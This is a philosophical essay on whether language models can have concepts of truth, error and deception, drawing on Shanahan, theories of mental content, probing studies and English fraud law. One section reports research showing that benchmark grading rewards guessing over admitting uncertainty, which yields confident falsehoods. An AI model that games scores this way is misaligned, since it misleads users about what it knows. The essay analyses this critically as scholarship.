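# Whether language models can have concepts of truth and error

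## The argument and what it assumes

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Systems built on these models, such as ChatGPT, answer questions fluently, but some of their answers are false. Researchers usually call these false answers "hallucinations". Computer scientists, psychologists and philosophers disagree about whether they are also mistakes in the sense that people make mistakes. Someone who mistakenly names Sydney as the capital of Australia has a false belief and can later realize that it is false. Many people deny that anything comparable happens in a language model, because they think a model has no concept of truth or error.

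### The popular argument

The argument often comes up after someone complains that chatbots make things up and someone else replies that people believe nonsense too. In one such exchange, in a 2025 forum thread, a contributor responded that the trouble with models is that they have "no concept" of truth or fiction, mistake or success, rather than that something may deceive them. People can fall for a deceit without noticing, the contributor added, but they at least know that deceit exists.

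Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, makes a version of this argument in Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence* (2026). He asks readers to imagine a doctor who has never encountered a body and has only read millions of patient reports. He also describes an experiment in which he and his colleagues asked 50 people and six language models to rate the credibility of news sources and justify their ratings. Even when the models and the people reached similar conclusions, the models' justifications drew on patterns of language, while the people referred to outside facts, earlier events and their own experience. Quattrociocchi grants that people are often wrong too, but he sees a deeper problem with models, which he says cannot tell their hallucinations from their sound answers because they "cannot represent truth."

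The experiment alone is not enough to establish that conclusion, because it compared written justifications, which are weak evidence of how a model or a person arrived at a rating. The stronger support is an account of how models produce text, which Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) set out in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*. Given the text so far, c = (w₁, …, wₜ), the model computes a probability distribution P(· | c) over every token in its vocabulary. A program draws the next token from that distribution and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. True and false sentences are both drawn from the same distribution. The three researchers infer from this that nothing inside the model separates truthful continuations from false ones. They also hold that when a model outputs "I'm not sure", the phrase doesn't reflect any internal confidence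 signal, and that search tools make such a system more convincing but not more knowledgeable.

Both sides accept that a language model samples true and false sentences from the same distribution. They disagree about whether this shows that the model lacks concepts of truth and error. The network might still process true and false statements quite differently when it computes the distribution, much as a person can tell truth from error even though both come out of the same mouth. Settling the question requires examining the network's internal computations.

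### How developers build the models

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the stages of model development. In pre-training, the network processes billions or trillions of examples, and the developers' algorithm adjusts the strengths of its connections whenever its predictions are inaccurate. The resulting base model only continues text, so it may follow a question with an answer or with five more questions, as on an exam sheet.

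Post-training turns a base model into an assistant model, one that answers users. Developers train the base model further on example answers and with reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. The reward may come from human ratings or, for mathematics and computer code, from an automatic check of whether the answer is right. A reasoning model is an assistant model also trained to write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before it answers. Developers can also connect a model to tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code, and let it act on what the tools return. All these models still produce their output one token at a time.

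Researchers can partly inspect what happens inside the network. It computes in layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers for each token, called the hidden state. To find out whether hidden states carry some piece of information, researchers train a simple classifier called a probe. To test for truth, they feed the model statements they know to be true or false, record the hidden states h, and fit weights w and a constant b so that w·h + b is positive for true statements and negative for false ones. Then they try the probe on statements not used in the fitting. If it classifies them correctly, the hidden states differ systematically between true and false statements, but this doesn't show whether the model uses the difference.

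### Propositions, beliefs and concepts

A proposition is what a declarative sentence expresses, and it is true or false. A belief is an attitude to a proposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2002) gives the general form "S A that P", where S is the subject, A the attitude and P the proposition, as in "Roshini believes that snow is white". Hopes and desires are attitudes too, but they succeed or fail differently. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*, a belief is true if and only if the world is the way the believer takes it to be, while a desire that doesn't match the world is unsatisfied rather than false.

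Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in *Belief*, define belief as the attitude people have when they regard something as true. The current entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers two wordings: taking something to be the case, or regarding it as true. The choice makes no difference for most purposes, but it may matter a great deal for language models. Someone can take it that a mug is on the desk, and reach for it, without thinking about truth, whereas regarding a claim as true seems to require the idea of truth.

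Many philosophers and cognitive scientists are functionalists about belief. They identify a belief by its causal role: what typically produces it, what actions it leads to and how it interacts with other mental states. Most expect beliefs to respond more or less to evidence, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes.

Thoughts are made up of concepts. In an example from Shea (2024), in *Concepts*, the thought that birds fly uses a concept of birds and a concept of flying, and the thinker can recombine either with other concepts. Cognitive scientists now usually take concepts to be mental representations rather than abilities, though Margolis and Laurence (2023), in *Concepts*, warn that their nature is in dispute. The dispute affects how to find out whether a model has the concept of a mistake, which is the understanding that things can differ from how one takes them to be. If concepts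 are representations, one would look for it in the model's hidden states, whereas if they are abilities, one would test whether the model can doubt a claim, check it and take it back.

### Shanahan's version

Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London gave a careful early statement of the argument in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), which compares two short conversations. Alice asks Bob which country is south of Rwanda, and he says he thinks it is Burundi. Bob is often wrong about such things, so Alice asks BOT, an imaginary question-answering system built on a language model. BOT gives the same answer, and Alice might reasonably remark that both Bob and BOT knew.

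Bob and BOT produce their answers in very different ways. Bob understands that a person has asked him something and that his reply will affect what she believes, and he intends to tell her a fact. If the fact comes into doubt, he can look it up, ask someone who knows, think it over or debate it with others, and in each case he submits to standards outside himself. BOT consists of a model and some software around it. Before Alice's question reaches the model, the software adds a few lines in front of it, written like a play script in which a knowledgeable AI answers a human's questions. The model computes how the script would probably continue. Shanahan describes Alice as really asking which words are likely to come next, given the statistics of a vast body of human writing.

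Shanahan uses examples to show that this is a different question from hers. A model will complete "Twinkle twinkle" with "little star", but this doesn't show that it knows a fact, because the words don't state one. It uses the same procedure to name Neil Armstrong as the first person on the Moon and the Shire as the place Frodo went home to. The first is history and the second is fiction, but next-token prediction doesn't distinguish between them. Shanahan concludes that the bare model, the network without any software around it, "has no notion of truth or falsehood". His reason is that nothing it can do much resembles what people do when they apply these ideas. So for him, having the concept of truth depends at least partly on being able to use it.

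The nursery rhyme proves only that producing the right word is not enough for knowledge. A model might still have a better basis for some right words than for others.

Shanahan anticipates the reply that training may have produced mechanisms inside the network that deserve to count as knowledge or belief. He allows that a model contains knowledge in the way an encyclopedia does. But he argues that the mechanisms, "whatever they are", cannot be sensitive to the truth of the word sequences the model predicts, because the model has no access to any reality against which to measure them. This is the boldest step in the paper, and Shanahan does not inspect a network to support it. Human writing contains a good deal of information about the world, and a network might learn from it to tell true statements from false ones, at least on familiar subjects, without any other access to what the statements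 describe.

The step assumes that something can have beliefs about the shared world, in the fullest sense, only if it can update its beliefs appropriately in light of evidence from that world. Shanahan notes that this resembles the philosopher Donald Davidson's argument that a believer must have the idea of a mistake, but he distinguishes his own point from it.

Shanahan says that larger systems might meet the condition. If a system regularly consulted a reliable website and used it to correct its predictions, talk of its beliefs would become more compelling. If it formed hypotheses about an image, verified them and adjusted its model to avoid the false ones, such talk would "perhaps be less problematic". Most image-reading systems of the time did not do this, and one might report a dog because it had detected a kennel. He advises caution even for a robot that acts on a language model's suggestions,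 because the model learned language from text alone, not among other speakers.

In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) says his argument is about how we use the word "belief". It is not always appropriate to speak of belief when a model outputs a sentence, even where it would be appropriate if a person had said the same thing. He rejects critics' reading of the argument as a claim that a model is "just" a predictor and therefore can have no beliefs. We ordinarily speak of belief in situations where, for example, someone asks whether a pot is full of water and someone else walks over, looks in and reports back. A simple chatbot cannot do that. The need for caution gradually lessens as a system gains vision, web access, the ability to run code and finally a body.

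By that standard, the argument applies less widely than it did in 2022, because ChatGPT now has web access and developers give AI agents browsers and memory. Shanahan held that fine-tuning on human ratings alters little, because the model then merely predicts which likely words the raters would approve of. That description fits less well when the reward depends on an automatic check of whether a sum is right or a program works, rather than on human approval. These changes make "it only learned what text looks like" a less complete account of the systems people use, though they do not show that such systems have the concept of truth.

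### The premises

Set out step by step, the argument runs:

1. A language model learns only which text tends to follow which, and produces its answers from that alone.
2. A system of this kind has no concept of truth and no concept of a mistake.
3. Only something that has these concepts can make a mistake or fall victim to deception.
4. People have these concepts, even at the moment when somebody is fooling them.
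5. So a model's falsehoods are neither mistakes nor signs that anyone has deceived it, whereas a person's may be either.

Premise 1 is meant to support premise 2. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025), a philosophical paper, argues that training aims throughout at predicting tokens, so if models have any implicit beliefs at all, these are beliefs about statistical correlations between tokens. This explains much of the argument's appeal. If most people who write about some battle get its date wrong, a model that outputs the wrong date has predicted the text well, and on this view it has made no claim about the battle. But on the same view, the model can still be wrong about the next token.

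Premise 3 usually goes unstated. Without it, the claim is only that people can be deceived and also have the concepts, while models lack the concepts. That difference could matter a lot in practice, because a person who knows what it is to be fooled can wonder whether it has happened and check. But it doesn't settle whether models can be mistaken or deceived. They might be deceivable without being aware of it. This modest reading fits the forum contributor's wording best, since the contributor sets deception aside and points to something else that people "at least" have.

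Premise 3 makes being deceived depend on having concepts of truth and error. The reasoning is that to deceive someone is to get them to hold a falsehood as true, which is impossible with something that cannot hold anything as true. The conclusion follows only on this reading, which is also the only one on which premise 3 needs a defence. Shanahan's condition on belief provides part of the defence, since a system that cannot update on evidence has no beliefs in the full sense and therefore no false ones. But it does not establish premise 3. A dog that looks for a ball behind the sofa, finds nothing and tries the garden has responded to evidence from the world, yet few people would say it has a concept of truth.

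### Two predictions

The forum contributor also made two claims that experiments can test. The first is that the idea of a mistake enters a conversation only when the user introduces it. If so, a model that has made an error should carry on until somebody objects, however long the text gets. This claim concerns only the model's own errors. If it covered errors in general, there would already be evidence against it, because *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) reports that models often fact-check a false belief that a user mentions in passing.

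The second claim is that a user can get a model to "correct" a right answer as easily as a wrong one. A test would compare how often the model changes wrong answers after a challenge with how often it changes right ones. The challenge must not hint at whether the answer was right ("Are you sure?" will do). Equal rates would support the contributor's claim.

Results of this kind are easy to misread because a model's score can fall under challenge even when it is more likely to change wrong answers than right ones. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 questions right and, when challenged, changes half of its wrong answers and a tenth of its right ones. It is five times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one, so it is plainly responding to something connected with correctness. But its total score falls, because it has changed nine right answers and only five wrong ones.

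The contributor made an exception to the second claim for cases where the training data contain many examples of people standing by what they said. A defender can use that exception to explain away almost any steadfast model. The link to premise 2 is also weak in the other direction. A model might catch its own mistakes using an error signal, an internal quantity that varies with whether its output is wrong, without understanding what a mistake is. And a person can back down under questioning without losing the concept.

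### Where the objections fall

There are several objections to premise 1. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, accept that engineers build models through next-token prediction but deny that this fully describes the result. Probing experiments support the same point. If a model's hidden states separate true statements from false ones, then training on text has taught it more than what sounds likely. Tools and automatic checks also count against premise 1 for the larger systems that include them, because those systems' answers no longer depend on text statistics alone.

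Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, challenge an assumption often made alongside the argument, that models have no beliefs that could be false. They asked a range of models 16 differently framed questions about each of 500 cases in three domains: whether a patient has kidney disease, whether a given player in a game of Werewolf is the hidden enemy, and which way a social science experiment came out. They inferred a model's degree of belief, a single number between 0 and 1, from its answers to some of the questions, and used that number to predict its remaining answers. For the most capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order roughly 80 to 95 per cent of the time; for weaker models they did much worse. The notion of belief is therefore useful for predicting what the strongest models will do. Shanahan could accept that and still decline to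 say that models have beliefs in the full sense, since he allows talk of a chatbot's beliefs as a convenient way of making sense of it. The result does not bear on premise 2 either, because a degree of belief about a patient's kidneys is not a thought about beliefs.

Premise 2 can be disputed because it depends on what having the concept of truth requires. If it requires only mastering the rule that a sentence "p" is true if and only if p, a model may easily qualify. If it requires understanding that a sincere and well-supported claim is still incorrect when it is false, the question is harder. Tests of whether models can distinguish what someone believes from what is true, and whether they find their own errors, are also relevant to this premise.

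Animals and small children are evidence against premise 3, since they seem to be fooled without being able to say what being fooled is. Davidson's argument is the main support for the premise. The old retort that people are no better, which set off the forum exchange, is an objection to premise 4. Even if it succeeded, it would show only that people get by without these concepts more often than they suppose. It would not affect premise 2, so it would not help the case that models have the concepts.

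## When an internal state can be false

A frog flicks its tongue at anything small, dark and moving, and this usually gets it a fly. If an experimenter rolls a dark pellet past, the frog snaps at that too. Most people would say the frog has made a mistake, though hardly anyone believes it thinks about truth. According to premise 3 of the argument, only something with the concepts of truth and error can make a mistake. If both judgments about the frog are right, this premise is either false or relies on a more demanding sense of "mistake".

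In the least demanding sense, an internal state is false if it misrepresents the world, meaning that it represents the world as being a way it is not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of someone who glimpses crumpled paper blowing down a street and sees it as a cat. The paper is the target of the representation, and "cat" is its content. Misrepresentation is a mismatch between the two, and it can occur even if the perceiver can't notice it. But a state must have content to misrepresent anything, and it is hard to explain where that content comes from. For example, flies and pellets can both cause the same state in a frog, and a theory of content has to explain why the state should count as false when a pellet causes it.

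### The disjunction problem

The simplest theory is that a state represents whatever causes it. On this theory, the frog's state can never be false. If pellets sometimes cause it, its content is "fly or pellet", so the state is true even when a pellet causes it. The philosopher Jerry Fodor pressed this objection in the 1980s. Philosophers call it the disjunction problem because each new cause adds another "or" to what should be a single content.

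The problem also affects language models. Suppose a probe finds a pattern in a model's hidden states that appears when the text is about cats and occasionally when it is about small dogs. The pattern might mean "cat" and sometimes be wrong, or it might mean "cat or small dog" and always be right. The correlation is the same in both cases, so measuring it more precisely won't show which meaning is correct.

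Many philosophers have tried to solve the problem by appealing to biological function. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function, because pumping helped ancestral animals survive and so explains why animals have hearts. A heart that cannot pump still has that function, which is why doctors call it diseased. A state may likewise have the function of matching some condition in the world and fail to match it. Such theories are called teleological, from the Greek for "purpose", but they don't assume that anyone designed the frog or that its brain has any obligation.

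### Three theories of function

Fred Dretske held that a state indicates a condition if, in normal background circumstances, the condition is certain to hold whenever the state occurs. A ringing doorbell indicates that someone is at the door, provided that nothing else, such as a squirrel, rings it. Indication in this sense cannot be wrong, so Dretske proposed that a state represents what it has the *function* of indicating. A state acquires this function when learning, or some similar process, recruits it to control behaviour because of what it indicates. If the state later occurs when the condition does not hold, it is false.

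Dretske used certain ocean bacteria to show that whether an internal state is in error can depend on what its function is taken to be. The bacteria contain tiny magnets that steer them along the Earth's magnetic field, down to oxygen-free sediment. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them upwards to their death. The bacteria have then misrepresented where the oxygen-free conditions are if the magnets' function is to indicate those conditions, but they have made no error if the function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. Dretske's answer was to require that a creature capable of misrepresentation be able to learn any number of new ways to detect the same thing. If a dog learns to recognise dinner by its smell, then by the rattle of the bowl, and later by the time of day, its internal state is hard to tie to any one of these cues.

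Barry Loewer objected that a dog stops learning when it dies, so the cues it ever learns to use form a finite list. Its state might therefore represent only "one of the cues on this list". The learning requirement also seems to rule out false states in innate perceptual systems, which is awkward if the frog was meant to be the model of a simple error. Dretske later dropped the requirement as a general condition on having content.

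In Ruth Millikan's theory, what a state represents depends on the system that uses it, which she calls its consumer. In the frog this is the prey-catching system. Ancestral frogs' snaps fed them only when there was food where the tongue landed, and those successful snaps explain why frogs still have the system. So the state represents that there is frog food at that spot, and it is false when a pellet causes it. Millikan requires only that the state matched the presence of food often enough for frogs to benefit, not that it was reliable.

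The main difficulty for Millikan's theory is that it may make contents too specific. A snap also failed to help if the fly carried a disease or a crow was standing nearby, so the content might have to be "uninfected food with no crow nearby". Paul Pietroski made a related objection with an invented species, the kimu. A mutation gives these colour-blind creatures an inner state that red things trigger. They enjoy it, so every morning they climb a hill to see something red, which keeps them away from predators called snorf that hunt in the valley. Because the mutation spread by helping kimu escape the snorf, Millikan's theory implies that the state represents the absence of snorf rather than the colour red, even in a kimu that has never met a snorf and couldn't recognise one. Millikan accepts this consequence.

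On Karen Neander's theory, the frog's state instead represents something small, dark and moving, because the frog's visual system responds to those features and cannot detect nutrition. The pellet is small, dark and moving, so the state represents it correctly. A brain-damaged frog that lunges at the experimenter's hand does misrepresent the hand. The dispute is still open, and according to *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, the consensus is that none of the many replies to Fodor's version of the problem is convincing.

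It is therefore uncertain whether the frog with the pellet is in error, which makes the usual textbook example weaker than it looks. But the theories of Dretske, Millikan and Neander all allow a system to have false internal states without understanding what falsehood is. If any theory of this kind is right, a defender of premise 3 must mean more by "mistake" than a false internal state, and the obvious candidate is a false belief.

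### What training selects for

These theories apply to a language model only if something in its history plays the role of natural selection. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) proposes that training does. Pre-training reduces the loss, a number that is large when the model gave a low probability to the token that came next. On this proposal, the function of a configuration of connections is whatever it does to keep the loss low.

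The analogy is inexact because natural selection works on a population of competing variants, while training repeatedly adjusts a single network. Teleological theories also allow for other processes, including learning and conditioning, and some philosophers would count any process that retains some features and discards others. Philosophers have not agreed on which processes count.

Even if training does give a model's states functions, they may be the wrong ones. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) argues that a model's states can be about the world only if they have a function directed at things in the world, and that such a function is hard to find in pre-training. The difficulty is that pre-training compares the model's output only with the next token. Indirect contact with the world is not the problem, since people today can think about Aristotle even though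 they are connected to him only through texts and testimony.

Someone could describe a language model as a device that multiplies numbers. People who call it a "next-token predictor" reject that description as too thin, because the arithmetic is there to predict tokens and training rewards it for doing so. Grzankowski and colleagues argue that the same kind of reasoning supports going a little further and asking what the model does in order to predict tokens.

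### A piece in the wrong place

In the early 2020s, researchers trained small networks on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing them a board, and found they could read the position of the discs from the networks' hidden states. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* takes such results to show that a network may represent the state of the board in order to work out what comes next. These networks are far simpler than current language models, but they make the question more definite because nobody disputes what the true position is.

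In Othello, a player may place a disc only where it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. Suppose that after thirty moves the network's internal board has a white disc on a square where the real disc is black, but the colour of that disc doesn't affect which moves are legal next, so the network's predictions are as good as ever. Is anything wrong with its internal state?

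If the state's only function is to produce good predictions, nothing is wrong, but on Millikan's theory something probably is. The later layers are the consumers of the internal board, and they have produced good predictions because it usually matched the real one. Training preserved the arrangement because of this match. The state therefore has the function of matching the board, and it is false when it fails to match, even if the error does no harm. Similarly, a frog's internal state is false when it snaps at a pellet, even if the frog has already eaten enough.

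The "white disc" pattern is still false if it represents the list of moves rather than a board. An opponent could favour this reading because the list completely fixes the position, so any claim about a disc can be restated as a claim about the list. Fodor raised a similar worry about triangles. A closed figure has three sides if and only if it has three angles, so it is unclear how a history of selection could favour representing one rather than the other. But if the pattern means "these moves belong to the set that leaves this square white", it is false because the moves don't belong to that set. The error disappears only on the narrowest reading, where the pattern concerns nothing but the probabilities of the next move.

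Ordinary text does not determine the facts it describes in the way that a list of moves determines the position in a game. When most writers share an error, such as the wrong date for a battle, representing that error helps a model predict the text but makes its representation of the world less accurate.

### The argument from the training objective

This gap between text and world supports a short argument: developers train models to make their text likely, likelihood is not truth, and so nothing in the models concerns truth. The second step is easy to defend. *Against All Likelihood* (Lopez-Paz, 2026) argues that likelihood is neither necessary nor sufficient for truth. Somebody wins the lottery every day, though each win was very unlikely, and a lie that appears a million times in the training text becomes probable without becoming true. Even on a question with two possible answers, loss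 is a poor guide to which model is right. A model that gives the correct answer a probability of 51 per cent has a loss of 0.67, and one that gives it 49 per cent has a loss of 0.71. These losses are close, but if each model outputs its more probable answer, only the first is right.

Lopez-Paz proposes invariance as a better sign of truth. If a text corpus endlessly repeated that Berlin is the capital of France, a model trained on it would output "Berlin". A person would also ask whether the claim held up across newspapers, teachers and encyclopedias that had not copied one another. As a rough equivalent for models, he suggests asking the same question from several perspectives, such as those of a rheumatologist, a haematologist and an endocrinologist considering the same symptoms, and keeping only what all the answers share. He has sketched this method but not tested it, and he says its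 main weakness is that one model's answers are not independent sources, so they can all share an error that runs through its training text.

None of this supports the final step of the short argument. Lopez-Paz's own procedure relies on the model already having learned a good deal about the world, and he expects large bodies of text to contain many clues about how the world works. He also says that "Paris is the capital of France" is probable because it is true. If people often write something because it is true, a system that predicts their writing may do better by tracking what is true.

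*Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) grants, for the sake of argument, that a model's internal states may represent the world, but points out that not every representation is a belief. Someone who only imagines being head chef at a French restaurant is not making a mistake, but someone who falsely believes it is, even if the belief makes them more confident in the kitchen. This is because truth is the standard of correctness for belief. The paper argues that a base model's states have a different standard, which is how well they help capture the training text. A simpler but inaccurate picture of the world would meet that standard if it predicted the text best.

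On this argument, a state in a base model could be false, but its falsehood would not be a defect. A teleological theorist can reply that it would be. The heart contributes to survival by pumping, and a heart that has stopped pumping is defective even while a machine keeps the patient alive. Similarly, a state might have the function of lowering the loss by tracking the world, and it would then be defective when false, even if the loss stayed low. This reply works best for subjects that people mostly write about accurately. It works badly for popular misconceptions, because a state that matched the facts would have raised the loss, and training would have favoured one that matched what people write.

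Hofweber and colleagues limit their argument to base models. When developers reward an assistant model for truthful answers, training favours internal states partly because they contribute to truthfulness, so truth can become part of the standard of correctness for those states. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) similarly concludes that training on human ratings may give a model the historical connection to the world that meaning requires, even without a body or access to images. The effect of such training depends on the raters, since a rater who holds a misconception will reinforce it in the model.

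### Why prediction and grading produce falsehoods

If training can favour states that track the world, it may seem puzzling that models output so many confident falsehoods. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, show mathematically that a base model would produce them even if its training text contained no errors at all. They compare generating statements with an easier task, sorting statements into valid and false ones. Half the statements to be sorted come from the error-free text and half are false ones picked at random. Any base model can serve as a sorter: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a threshold, which is 1 divided by the number of possible false statements. Their central result is:

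generation error ≥ 2 × sorting error − (number of valid statements ÷ number of possible false ones) − δ

In words, a base model's rate of producing falsehoods is at least twice its rate of missorting statements, minus two corrections that are usually small. The first correction is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right. The second, δ, measures poor calibration as the difference between how often the model's own output passes the threshold and how often genuine text does. Pre-training tends to make δ small, because if it were large, simply rescaling the model's probabilities would improve its predictions.

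Guessing a birthday illustrates the inequality. Suppose a model has learned nothing about when someone was born, has to name a date, and gives each of 365 dates the same probability. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364. Each date has a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold, so the model classifies them all as false. It therefore misclassifies all the valid statements, which are half of the total. No date passes the threshold, so δ is zero. The inequality gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7 per cent, about what one would expect from guessing at random.

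Kalai and colleagues show that a base model's error rate on arbitrary facts like these should be at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in the training text. If a fifth of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about a fifth of them wrong. Capital cities appear many times, and models seldom get them wrong.

This result does not make falsehoods inevitable for every system. A program that answers from a database and a calculator, and otherwise outputs "I don't know", would never produce one. Kalai and colleagues blame grading for the falsehoods that assistant models still produce. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark each answer right or wrong and give nothing for "I don't know", so a guess can gain a point and never lose one. The peer-reviewed version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*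 (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini, which answered nearly everything and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time, scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer. Kalai and colleagues recommend stating in the question how many points a wrong answer loses. If a wrong answer loses three points and a right one gains one, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 75 per cent likely to be right.

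This result partly supports the popular argument, because a model that accurately predicts error-free text still produces falsehoods. But the same proof links those falsehoods to the model's failures to sort valid statements from random errors. On subjects where the model sorts well, its probabilities do separate the two. They might not separate true statements from popular misconceptions, because the proof assumes text that contains no misconceptions.

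The analysis also shows why a false answer need not come from a false internal state. The model that spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates may output "3 July", but nothing inside it represents the person as born on that date. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. That looks more like guessing than a settled error. So some hallucinations are probably not misrepresentations, but others may well be, such as when a model repeats a widespread myth it learned from its training text.

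### The comparison with evolution

Natural selection favoured brains that helped their owners survive and reproduce, and true beliefs mattered only so far as they contributed to that. Yet few people conclude that human beliefs have nothing to do with truth. By the same reasoning, having an objective other than truth doesn't show that nothing in a system concerns truth.

The usual explanation is that true representations are useful for almost any purpose. Robert Nozick, whom Lopez-Paz quotes, suggested that people originally valued truth because it helped them cope with dangers and opportunities better than falsehood did. A defender of models can say the same about prediction: an accurate internal representation of the board helps a model predict Othello moves, just as an accurate sense of where food is helps a frog eat. But falsehoods can also be useful, as when a comforting illusion helps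 someone persevere or when reproducing a myth that most writers repeat helps a model predict text.

Defenders of the popular argument can answer that evolution isn't the only influence on human beliefs, because people also learn from the consequences of their errors. Someone who reaches for a mug that isn't there grasps nothing, and someone who invents birthdays, as Kalai and colleagues observe, soon ends up embarrassed. During pre-training, a base model is corrected only by more text, and where the text is wrong, the correction makes the model worse. This difference is real but not permanent, since developers now also train models on the results of running code and checking answers. It is a reason to expect human beliefs to match the facts more closely than a base model's states do, but it doesn't show that those states have no connection with the facts, which the argument from the training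 objective needed to establish.

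## What it takes to be deceived

A hiker takes the left fork in a road and never reaches the village she was looking for. She may have misread her map, or asked a farmer who was mistaken about the way. Or the farmer may have known that the village lay to the right and sent her left to keep her off his land. In each case she believes the same falsehood, that the left fork leads to the village, but only the lying farmer deceived her. Deception differs from plain error and accidental misinformation in how the falsehood arises, because a deceiver intentionally causes someone else to take something false to be true.

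She might also go left without believing anything false. She may be playing a game with her children in which a dragon guards the right-hand path. Or she may be following a guide who told her to turn left without giving a reason, and have no view about where the path goes. Someone watching from behind couldn't tell her from the hiker the farmer fooled, but her later behaviour would show the difference. The deceived hiker will send other walkers to the left and will be surprised to arrive at a quarry. The player stops avoiding the right-hand path when the game ends, and the follower turns right as soon as the guide says so. A language model that repeats a falsehood could resemble any of these hikers, so its output alone doesn't show that anyone has deceived it.

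Something can happen "by design" without anyone planning it. A hoverfly has no sting, but it has a wasp's stripes because birds tend to leave striped insects alone. A bird that passes up a hoverfly is a victim of mimicry, even though the hoverfly intends nothing.

### Victims without the concept

According to Premise 3 of the popular argument, only something with the concepts of truth and error can be deceived. The bird, like the frog with its pellet, is weak evidence against this, because its internal state may mean only "striped insect", in which case it is true. Better evidence comes from animals that act on something false. When a fox comes near its nest, a plover may drag one wing along the ground as if it were broken. The fox follows what looks like an easy catch, and the plover flies off once the fox is far from the eggs. When an owner pretends to throw a ball, the dog runs out, searches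 the grass, comes back and inspects the owner's hand. After a few rounds, it may wait until it sees the ball leave the hand.

It is natural to say that the dog took the ball to be in the grass and then stopped doing so. It can do both without thinking that it was wrong, because the new information replaces the old. It can even become harder to fool without having a concept of fooling. A defender of premise 3 can reply that the dog had only an expectation, not a belief, and that only believers can be deceived in the full sense. But then the premise depends on whether belief requires the idea of a mistake, as Davidson argued, and examples of fooled animals can't settle that.

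Small children raise the same difficulty. If a parent closes a hand around a toy and then secretly slips the toy into a pocket, a one-year-old will open the empty hand to get it. But on the standard false-belief tasks, most children cannot say what a mistaken person will do until they are about four. If being deceived required that ability, most three-year-olds could not be deceived. Some psychologists think that infants grasp false beliefs long before they can answer questions about them. If so, infants are a poor counterexample to premise 3, but the dog is still a good one.

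Adults have the concept, but it usually plays no part in their being fooled. Someone who buys a forged concert ticket is thinking about the concert. The concept might have protected her if it had led her to suspect a forgery and check the ticket. It also lets her realise afterwards what happened and warn her friends. Some deceptions require a victim who has the concept. A poker player with a strong hand may act nervous so that an opponent will suspect a bluff, and this works only if the opponent knows that players try to mislead one another.

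Simple tricks can work on victims that have no concept of a mistake, so being deceived is evidence only that the victim can have false beliefs. It would also be evidence that the victim has the concept of a mistake only if having any belief required that concept.

### The victim in English law

For decades several English crimes depended on deception, so courts had to decide what a victim of deception must be like. Mr Justice Buckley gave a much-quoted definition in *In re London and Globe Finance Corporation Ltd* (1903), where he allowed the liquidator of a failed company to spend its assets on prosecuting its former managing director. To deceive is "by falsehood to induce a state of mind", whereas to defraud is by deceit to induce a course of action. He meant the state of believing that a false thing is true, and the deceiver had to know or believe that it was false. The hoverfly would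 therefore not count as a deceiver. Because the victims in these cases were adults, it made no difference to the courts whether believing "that a thing is true" requires the idea of truth or only taking the thing to be so.

The Theft Act 1968 replaced the older term "false pretence" with "deception". *Fraud* (2002), a report by the Law Commission, which proposes reforms to the law of England and Wales, explains that the drafters wanted to shift attention from what the offender did to its effect on the victim's mind. Prosecutors therefore had to prove that the victim had formed a false belief and handed over the property at least partly because of it. A victim who was merely ignorant of a swindler's activities had not been deceived.

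Payment cards made this rule hard to apply. The card issuer guarantees payment even if the customer has stolen the card, so a shop assistant has little reason to wonder whether the customer is entitled to use it. The House of Lords nevertheless held, in one case about cheque guarantee cards and another about credit cards, that the merchant had been deceived, because an honest merchant would have refused the card on learning the truth. The Law Commission reported that many people found this reasoning artificial, and observed that shop assistants do not tend to think of themselves as deceived about a fact that doesn't interest them. In effect, the judges asked what the merchant would have done if better informed, rather than what the merchant believed. Someone who has never considered a matter can count as deceived under that test without believing anything false, unless accepting a card unthinkingly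 amounts to assuming that it is valid.

*Davies v Flackett* (1973) is usually cited for the doctrine that a machine cannot be deceived because it has no mind. The judges left open whether the Theft Acts might require a different answer, and in a 2004 extradition case the High Court denied that the decision was authority for the doctrine. But the Law Commission accepted the doctrine, reasoning that something without a mind cannot believe a proposition to be true or false. The doctrine left a gap in the law. Someone who got goods from a machine by trickery had normally committed theft, but someone who used another person's card details to buy internet access from a website might have committed no offence.

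One remedy was to extend the meaning of deception, as the Law Commission proposed in 2000. The Forgery and Counterfeiting Act 1981 had already done something similar by providing that inducing a person to accept a false document as genuine includes inducing a machine to respond to it as if it were genuine. Responses to the proposal persuaded the Commission that an extended meaning was too artificial, and it also came to think that deception was irrelevant. If one thief puts a foreign coin into a vending machine and another opens the machine with a screwdriver, both have stolen the contents, and it would be absurd to treat only the first as having misled anybody. The Commission recommended a new offence of obtaining services dishonestly, which would not require deception.

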